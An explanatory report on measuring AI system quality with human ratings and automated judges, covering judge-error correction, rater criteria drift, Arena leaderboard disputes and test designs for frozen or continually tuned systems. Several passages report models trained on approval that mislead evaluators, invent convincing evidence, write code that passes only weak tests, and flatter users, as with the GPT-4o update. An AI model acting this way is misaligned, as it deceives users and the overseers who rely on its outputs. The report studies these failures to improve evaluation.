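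Tuning a system against a judge is likely to create this difference. Suppose people accept half of the help desk's old answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Its raw pass rate is 60%. The team then tries many prompts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. People still accept half of the new answers, but more of the bad ones now have features that lead the judge to pass them, so its specificity on the new answers is only 0.50. The raw rate rises to 70%. Correcting both rates with the old error rates turns this false gain of 10 points into one of about 17. The team can avoid the mistake only by having people mark some of the new prompt's answers.

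Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case without any tuning against the judge. The paper compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two automated judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. Applying the same correction to both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The first judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The 33.0-point gap is consistent with a correction based on Qwen's answers, since 12.7 divided by 0.38 is about 33.

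Measuring the judge separately on each model helped only partly. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gave intervals too wide to be useful, such as −64 to +53 points. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals excluded the true gap.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A large difference is a clear warning against a shared correction, but a small one is not enough to justify it. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

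Even a valid correction may save little human work. Lyu and Thompson simulated cross-fitted estimates with human labels for 5% to 50% of their test tasks. At every share they tried, the intervals were wider than those from human ratings alone, by 2% to 12%. This included a rough allowance for uncertainty in fitting the judge, which may have been too large, but the estimates themselves were typically no more precise either. Judges that the researchers had fixed before seeing the test labels did slightly better when given a suitable weight. The spread of those estimates ranged from 4% smaller to 2% larger than with human ratings alone.

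The judges' weak agreement with individual workers explains why. After calibration, their scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in ratings. The greatest possible reduction in the standard error from a linear correction is then

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.085} \approx 4.3\%$$

which is what a team would gain from about 9% more human ratings. Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variation was probably disagreement among workers that no judge could predict. A judge could save much more on a task with clearer standards.

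### Raters who revise their criteria

These methods treat the human grades as fixed and correct, but people often change their standards as they work. Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use EvalGen. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them define those criteria, and some changed their earlier grades. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't settle all their criteria before they see any outputs.

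*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern, with people more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen outputs. The study asks whether they had discovered something that mattered or were reacting to peculiarities of those outputs. If they were reacting to peculiarities, the criteria are overfitted, and even a judge that follows them perfectly will be less useful on other answers.

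When raters' standards drift, a fixed set of labels can record several standards. Suppose the help desk's raters accept 60% of answers at first, then decide that an answer must include a link to the relevant policy. They would now reject a tenth of the answers they had accepted, so a judge that applies the new standard perfectly passes 54%. Measured against the old labels, that judge has a sensitivity of 0.90. The correction formula then divides 0.54 by 0.90 and returns 60%, the pass rate under the old standard.

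Raters can revise their old marks, but they should do so without seeing the judge's verdicts. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's verdict first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. If raters review their disagreements with the judge and change their marks to match, agreement will rise without any improvement in the judge. When raters do see the verdicts, Dietz and colleagues suggest including some that are deliberately wrong to check that people are paying attention.

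The help desk's raters could instead use the answers that tune the judge to settle their criteria, and write those criteria down before marking the calibration and test answers. Mixing in a few of the early answers would show whether their standards were still changing. If a later version of the assistant has a fault the criteria don't cover, the team should add it and have people re-mark the calibration answers by the new criteria before using the correction.

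## New ratings from the same source as the old ones

Fresh test questions don't protect the help desk from measure reuse. Suppose the team sets aside 100 questions, chooses a prompt without looking at them, and then has the same ten raters as before mark the answers. Approval rises by 10 points, of which perhaps 4 come from better answers and 6 from answers that suit the raters' blind spots. These raters would report a gain of about 10 points however many fresh questions the team used.

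### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can raise people's approval of a model without making it more accurate. (This is not the Wen who studied reward model accuracy.) They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the right answers. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

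The researchers trained the reading model in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

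They then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. For each task, the evaluators judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written each one. They earned more for correct verdicts.

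| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column compares the two versions only on questions that both got wrong. In the first row, the evaluators' error rate rose much more than approval did, so they must also have rejected more correct answers.

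Carelessness does not explain the results, because the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the original model's) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, yet the student's own tests found errors only in the original model's program. The trained model's programs were also harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics.

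In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the reading task. The code cut each passage to about 480 tokens before the model saw it. The researchers estimate that the remaining text was too short to settle the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

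They then fixed the setup that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward by losing accuracy. In a control run with the new model but with passages cut as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

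Chandna and colleagues replicated one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, since the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as realistic, because human evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

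That criticism seems right, but it weakens the study less as evidence about evaluation. Whatever led the models to argue that way, new evaluators judged new answers and approved more of them. A developer who trusted those verdicts would have reported a nonexistent gain of 6 to 14 points in correctness. Developers also make mistakes like the cut passages by accident, and they could have missed this one because approval rose.

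### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, the widely used model that then ran ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with users sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

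Before release, the update generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, although none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such A/B tests count thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test did not reuse data, because the users and conversations were new, but thumbs ratings helped both to train the model and to approve it.

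Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI has since committed to treating behavioural faults, including problems with deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. The early trials are probably the least independent of these measures, because they again collect users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users'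 long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI gives no figures for this explanation and calls it an early assessment. It has not reported retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so their part in the failure is plausible but unproven. The evidence about testing is stronger, because OpenAI had favourable user ratings when it released the model, which it withdrew within days.

### Whether raters reward flattery

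*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, reports evidence against the simple explanation suggested by the GPT-4o episode, that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it. The researchers examined conversations in which the user had made a claim, and used an automated judge to rate how far each answer agreed with it. On 99 held-out examples, the judge matched experts' verdicts about inappropriate agreement 93% of the time.

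The conversations came from three preference datasets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors who asked their own questions. Community Alignment contains choices by people recruited in five countries to capture a range of values. For each dataset, the researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

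| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, people chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. The worrying result is that Chatbot Arena visitors clearly favoured answers that agreed with their invalid moral claims.

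A weak preference can have a large effect once developers optimise for it. If people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 59% of the time, a reward model that learns this will score the agreeable one higher every time. A policy trained to maximise that score, with little penalty for moving away from the original model, could give the agreeable answer almost every time.

The study did not include ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. Like Chatbot Arena's votes, they come from people judging answers in their own conversations, so the Arena figures may be the better guide to them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what instructions they are given. This matters for testing as well as training. If a developer tuned a model on Arena votes and it began to endorse users' bad behaviour, the model would probably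 score higher in new Arena votes because of the change, while Community Alignment's raters might rate it lower.

### Votes that rank models and improve them

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote, and developers use the same votes and conversations to choose and improve models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The platform converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 11 points to winning 51.6%.

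This double use led to a public dispute in 2025. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million contests between models and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could keep the scores of rejected variants secret. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in these contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is unclear about the size of the benefit, putting it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. The operator, then named LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation behind the larger figure assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own analysis found a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

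The operator's figure is about right. For 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula for the best of many gives roughly 14 points. For 27 such variants with only 1,000 votes each, it gives about 22. If the variants differ in quality, the developer also gains by finding the one that voters like best, and LMArena is right to call that gain a real improvement.

Even a small boost in score can change a model's ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly answered that the gap is ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals overlap, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from that noise.

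This part of the dispute concerns data reuse. Fresh votes fix it, but how quickly depends on whether the platform still counts the old ones. If it pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 from after it, half of the boost remains. Counting only the later votes removes the boost immediately. Arena can do this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast from 1 July onwards, though the entry gives no reason.

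Singh and colleagues also argue that some developers receive far more Arena data than others. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena read the paper as claiming that open models account for only 8.8% of the platform's activity, and objected that the correct figure is 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

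To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena examples. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform. An automated judge compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The paper's claimed gain of up to 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

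LMArena objects that the result does not apply to its leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an automated judge and no human votes. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure, since nobody measured how many real votes the tuned models would win. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but that correlation may not hold for models tuned on Arena data. The flat MMLU scores don't show that the gains were meaningless, because picking the right answer on a multiple-choice test is a different skill from writing a good one. Training on Arena data probably helps a model win votes, but by an unknown amount.

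Any such gain involves measure reuse. The prompts and votes in the next round are mostly new, but they come from the same kind of visitor, so collecting more of them would confirm the higher score. (There is some data reuse too, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.) One of Meta's Llama 4 entries is a clear example. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that the entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. New votes could correct for any luck in that model's score, but the customisation would still raise it.

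The platform still permits most of these practices. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets developers test several private variants, learn the results privately, and receive conversation data to help them improve their models. Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes" from after the release. An earlier LMArena policy applied such a label only when developers had tested more than ten variants in parallel, but it required 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The current policy also doesn't include Singh and colleagues' proposals to publish every variant's score and set a fixed limit on private tests.

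Arena now also sells feedback from its voters through AI Evaluations, a service that offers AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how people respond to their models. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that the service started in September 2025 and had reached annualized revenue of 100 million dollars by June 2026. Customers can pay to learn more about the preferences of the people who will rank their models, which makes measure reuse easier. This is not evidence that they can buy a higher rank.

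Arena now measures more than preferences. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, launched in June 2026, uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. The Alignment Index, added in October, tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. These measures are partly independent of the votes, but they still draw on the platform's own users, and an automated judge scores at least one of the agent measures.

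### How independent the alternatives are

A new measure can expose a false gain only if its errors differ from those of the old one. Take the lasting errors of each measure, meaning the ones that extra ratings don't average away, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the errors have the same spread, follow normal distributions and are unrelated to true quality, then on average

$$\text{gain on the new measure} = \text{real gain} + \rho \times \text{false gain}$$

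In the example that opened this section, the help desk's real gain is 4 points and its false gain is 6. The original raters (ρ = 1) report a gain of 10 points, a measure with a correlation of 0.5 shows 7, and a fully independent one shows 4. At a correlation of 0.9, the new measure would give 9.4 points, which a test with a few hundred marks could not distinguish from 10. The team usually can't calculate ρ, but it can ask which faults would inflate the scores on both measures.

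Using different raters removes the effect of personal quirks, such as a dislike of long answers, but does less about weaknesses that most people share. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of held-out labelers almost as well as those of the labelers they had trained on, so a team's members may well share most of their errors too. A broader group helps when tastes differ. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes a leaderboard with voters in more than 100 countries, which ranks models separately by region, profession and age. Such a ranking can show that one group's favourite does badly with another. But hurried voters in any country are likely to miss a false claim that takes an hour to check.

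Experts with time and tools are more independent, mainly because of the time and tools rather than their expertise. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could program well, but with ten minutes and a few tests of their own, they missed faults that the full set of tests revealed. Experts who work for the developer may also share its assumptions. OpenAI's testers, for instance, know the company's written principles for model behaviour thoroughly, which helps them notice departures from those principles but perhaps not faults in the principles themselves.

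Asking a different question is the easiest change, because the same raters can answer it, but by itself it adds little independence. Chatbot Arena's voters had chosen the answer they preferred. Wen and colleagues' evaluators instead judged whether an answer was correct, and they still approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. A rater persuaded by a confident answer will probably call it both helpful and correct. The help desk would learn more by asking raters to find the sentence in the refund policy that supports the answer, because they would have to look at something the assistant did not write.

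Later outcomes can include facts that no rater could have known. A customer whose refund never arrives learns that the assistant's promise was false, however convincing it sounded. This makes outcomes largely independent of first impressions, but they arrive slowly and depend on other things, such as whether the courier was late. Some are also less independent than they seem, because a flattered user may remain satisfied for months, and people may use an assistant more often because they rely on it too much.

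Scoring on checkable tasks doesn't depend on opinion, but the checks can still be exploited. Wen and colleagues trained a programming model using the two simplest tests as the check, and it learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. A check is independent only if developers kept it out of the tuning, and even then it can miss failures it doesn't test for.

The help desk could use limited money well by having a product specialist check perhaps 50 of the 100 test answers, chosen at random, against the order system, while new raters judge all 100 for tone and clarity. If the new raters approve of an answer that the specialist rejects, the team should count it as a failure.

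### When approval is the goal

Arena's operators deny that tuning models to please voters is a fault. The Decoder quotes them as calling it "a positive thing" to help models optimise for "millions of people's preferences". In *$100M in eight months*, a message to Arena's users, chief executive Angelopoulos compares voting to democracy and tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards" their values.

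This reply settles the matter if the developer claims only that these people prefer the system, if they are the people it serves, and if they can judge what matters when they give the rating. A tool that makes birthday cards for its own users probably meets these conditions. If they like the cards, the tool works, so new ratings from the same users are the right test. The developer then only needs to avoid reusing data.

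The reply is weaker when the voters stand in for other people. Singh and colleagues report that Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, citing a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company that serves literature teachers can't assume its customers share those voters' preferences. The analogy with democracy is also limited, because a majority can decide what it wants from a model but not whether an answer is true.

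People's first reactions can also conflict with their later judgement. Users in the A/B test liked the new GPT-4o, but OpenAI says that user feedback after the release was among the evidence that led it to withdraw the update. The company also worried about effects that an immediate rating can't capture, such as emotional over-reliance. Both are reasons to doubt that OpenAI should have respected the users' choice in the test.

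Customers' ratings can show whether the help desk assistant's greeting is friendly, but not whether the assistant gave the right refund deadline, because a customer may be happy with a deadline that is too generous until the company refuses the refund.

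## Freezing the system and testing it on later feedback

Whichever measure the help desk chooses, the result applies only to the version of the assistant it tested. If someone corrects the prompt halfway through the test, or the company that hosts the model updates it, the score mixes two systems, one of which may no longer exist. The team therefore needs to freeze the configuration before collecting test feedback. If the assistant has to keep learning from customers, the team needs a different test design, in which it uses each piece of feedback to score the assistant before using it for tuning.

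### What has to stay fixed

The team has to freeze the assistant's prompt templates, search software and reference documents along with its model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that changing these parts can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code. The team also has to freeze its scoring method, because a stricter judge would lower the scores just as a decline in the assistant would.

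| Part | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company hosting it, and numerical precision if known |
| System prompt | Full text, including any template that inserts dates or customer details |
| Stored examples | The examples, and the rule that selects them for each question |
| Memory | A copy of its contents, and whether the assistant can add to it |
| Retrieval index | The documents the assistant can search, and the search software |
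| Tools | Versions, permissions, and the descriptions that the model reads |
| Sampling settings | Randomness, length limits and number of attempts |
| Filters | Anything that blocks or rewrites questions or answers |
| Judge | Its model version, prompt, examples and settings |
| Scoring and exclusions | The measure, the pass mark, the stopping date, and the treatment of missing ratings and duplicates |

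The team can't freeze every part of the system. If the company changes its refund policy during the test, an assistant with a frozen index will give customers the wrong deadline. The team can instead freeze the rule for updating the index and log every update. If the assistant writes notes as it works, the hundredth customer will use a different system than the first customer did. The team can make this memory read-only, or it can let the notes build up and report the results only as a test of that way of learning.

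Even a frozen system may answer the same request differently. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a hosted model's word probabilities vary slightly between identical requests. The server processes each request alongside whatever others arrive at the time, and may send the next one to different hardware. The team should therefore store every answer it scores, since it may not be able to reproduce it.

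### What hashes and dated plans can show

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one comma in the file will almost certainly produce a different hash. If the team sends an outsider the hashes of its prompt, index and scoring code before the test, the outsider can later check that the files haven't changed. Preregistration lets others check the plan in the same way, because the team publishes a dated statement of which version it will test, on which questions, by which measure and until when.

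Meiklejohn's rebuilt song recogniser uses both methods. It also hides the labels until the predictions are complete and keeps a permanent record of which version was scored on each test set.

A matching hash can't show that the developers wrote the file without seeing the test answers. Meiklejohn describes a check in which a recorded value agreed with a recalculated one, but both came from the same contaminated calculation, so their agreement wasn't independent confirmation. Stored thresholds, rankings and features carry test information if anyone used test results to compute them. After finding this leak and a separate measurement fault, the project deleted 1,120 derived files.

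Even with a dated plan, the team could have run the test privately the day before, or registered five plans and mentioned only the one that worked. An outsider can prevent a private run by withholding the questions until the team submits its hashes, and a public register of every plan would expose the other four. Neither precaution makes the measure valid, because if the raters reward short answers for being short, they will still do so when the system is frozen.

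### When the model belongs to someone else

A team that uses a model through a provider's API can record the model's name but can't hash its weights. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, warned that providers often updated such models silently. Mitra and Mahmud report that in the paper's case study, which used language models to detect toxic comments, 10.9% of predictions got worse across updates. Of the cases where overall accuracy rose, 87.9% still included predictions that went from right to wrong.

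One study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites this drop as happening without a version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions. The drop is evidence that two versions of one product can behave very differently, but not that a fixed version changed.

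To look for such movement directly, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, and none occurred on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and some of the changes may have made no practical difference to the answers. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details and two did not reply.

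*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as an evaluator, with eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After checking the protocol and the version name, the researchers concluded that only an unannounced update to the model could plausibly explain the change. But a fault in the software that reads the evaluator's replies could also produce eight exact zeros. The very small p-value rules out chance but doesn't help distinguish between these two causes.

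Providers' current policies let customers avoid the most obvious changes. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models. All nine offer versioned names, but only five document a fixed version that customers can select. Many customers instead use an alias, a stable name that the provider can point at a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google's auto-updated aliases follow its latest stable model. Anthropic's aliases also change over time, although it has published identifiers for fixed versions since its Claude 4.6 generation.

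None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they receive is the one in the published evaluation. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, though customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that matches the hash.

Frozen versions also expire and can behave differently on different hosts. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until September. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's API does not have.

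The help desk could avoid all this by downloading an open-weight model, hashing the weights and running it on its own machines. If it stays with a hosted model, it should select a fixed version and run the same set of questions before, during and after the test. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing language model systems, defines drift between versions t and t+1 as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

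where g is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or handing over to a person. Repeating the questions on an unchanged system gives a baseline, because ordinary randomness will alter some outcomes. The statistic misses a wrong refund deadline if both versions simply "answer", so the team also has to check correctness. *RADE* recommends using fresh questions alongside the repeated ones.

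A team comparing two prompts can also guard against hidden model updates by running both prompts during the same hours and in random order. An update will then affect both, so the comparison remains fair on average, although each prompt's score may come from a mixture of models.

### After the test set has been opened

Once the team has used the results to change the assistant, the test set can no longer provide an independent test of that assistant or any later version built from it. Meiklejohn notes that starting a new branch of the code, deleting the score or asking another AI agent to repeat the test does not restore the set's independence. The help desk could still use the same questions to test a tool that detects the language a customer is writing in, as long as the tool inherited no thresholds or exclusions from the earlier work. When it is unclear whether a test set is still independent,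 Meiklejohn treats it as opened.

A team that receives feedback regularly can plan how to reuse each batch. *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models* proposes several workflows for allocating new data, including one called a "serial waterfall". In a scheme of this kind, March's feedback could be the test set for March, part of the validation set in April and training data in May. Each month's ratings gradually lose their independence but remain useful, and every month has a new test set.

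### Scoring feedback before learning from it

Monthly test sets don't suit a system that changes several times a day, as Cursor's coding model can. Prequential evaluation, also known as progressive validation, lets developers use every rating for both testing and tuning by fixing the order. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) calls the rule "test-then-train". For the help desk it works like this:

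1. When a question arrives, the current version of the assistant answers it. The software stores the answer with the version's name.
2. When the customer's rating arrives, the software adds it to the score of the version that wrote the answer, even if a newer version is already in use.
3. Only then can the developers or the tuning software see the rating.
4. If tuning produces a new version, it answers later questions only. Nobody reruns it on old questions to replace their scores.
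5. The process repeats from step 1.

After t ratings, the prequential score is

$$\bar{y}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the customer approved of answer i and 0 otherwise. No rating influenced the version that earned it, so data reuse can't inflate the average. The score estimates the average approval rate of all the versions used so far, weighted by how many ratings each received.

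Because the prequential score averages over all ratings so far, it can be a poor guide to the current version. If approval is 60% over the first 500 ratings, 70% over the next 500 and 80% over the last 500, the prequential score is 70%. *Contextual One-Class Classification in Data Streams* (2019) instead scores only a sliding window of recent items. A short window responds quickly to changes but gives a noisy score. At 80% approval, the standard error is 4 percentage points for a window of 100 ratings and 1.8 for a window of 500.

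Selection bias returns if the team looks back over a year of updates, restores the version with the best score and reports that score. To avoid this, the team needs to put the restored version back into service and score it on later ratings. The order of testing and tuning also doesn't solve the problem of measure reuse, because customers who reward flattery this week will probably reward it next week.

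### Watching the score as it arrives

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a single check scheduled in advance. Suppose the team makes ten evenly spaced checks on a new prompt and stops as soon as the interval excludes the old approval rate. If the true approval rate hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% instead of 5%. If the team keeps checking indefinitely, a false alarm is almost certain.

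A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every rating, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value, so the team can check the results whenever it likes and stop for any reason.

The method works like a series of bets by an imaginary gambler, who starts with £1, can't borrow, and bets on each rating at odds that would be fair if the true approval rate were 70%. If the rate really is 70%, the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. The team can assign a gambler like this to every possible approval rate and reject a rate once its gambler reaches £20. The rates that remain form the interval.

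For yes/no ratings, a version of this argument that averages over many sizes of bet gives

$$\bar{y}_t \pm \frac{1}{2t}\sqrt{(t+r)\,\log\frac{t+r}{r\alpha^2}}$$

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and r is a positive number that the team fixes beforehand to decide when the interval will be tightest relative to an ordinary one. With r set to 100, the margins compare as follows at an approval rate of 70%:

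| Ratings so far | Confidence sequence | Ordinary interval, one look |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±18.3 points | ±9.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.8 points | ±2.8 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.6 points | ±0.9 points |

The margin is wider because it must remain valid whenever testing stops. The formula also works for prequential scores, even though earlier ratings shaped the later versions. The interval then covers the average of the approval rates that each version had when it answered. It does not apply to next month's customers or to customers who never leave a rating.

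### Keeping some users on the old version

A prequential score can rise even if tuning didn't help, for example because customers ask easier questions once the Christmas returns are over. The team can check by keeping a random tenth of its customers on a frozen old version. Both groups then experience the same season, prices and delivery problems, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect of the updates.

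With a small comparison group, it takes time to get a clear result. With 1,000 ratings a week and approval near 70%, a 900 to 100 split gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the weekly difference, compared with 2.9 for an equal split. After ten weeks, the error for the 900 to 100 split falls to 1.5 points, if the updated version's advantage stays about the same. Meanwhile, a tenth of customers miss any improvements, and the comparison has to end if the provider retires the old model.

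Different versions can also attract ratings from different people. Suppose each version satisfies 700 of every 1,000 customers. With the old version, 10% of satisfied customers and 30% of dissatisfied customers leave a rating, which produces 70 good ratings and 90 bad ones, or 44% approval. The new version ends each successful conversation with a friendly request for feedback, and 20% of satisfied customers respond. Approval rises to 61%, although the number of satisfied customers hasn't changed.

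Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they then differ in who responds. The team has to measure something for every customer it assigned, such as whether they wrote in again within a week, or survey a random sample from each group and follow up with people who don't reply. It should also randomize by customer instead of by question, since a bad first answer affects what the customer asks next. If the assistant has a memory, each group needs its own copy, or information saved by the new version will reach the old one.

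### Planned updates to medical devices

Medical device regulators have had to turn these ideas into rules. A locked algorithm gives the same result for the same input until its manufacturer releases a change, while an adaptive algorithm changes as it learns from new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new marketing submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Submitting one each time would be impractical for an algorithm that changes every month. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

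The FDA's current guidance is the final version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dated August 2025. A plan has to describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The guidance also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can face legal action.

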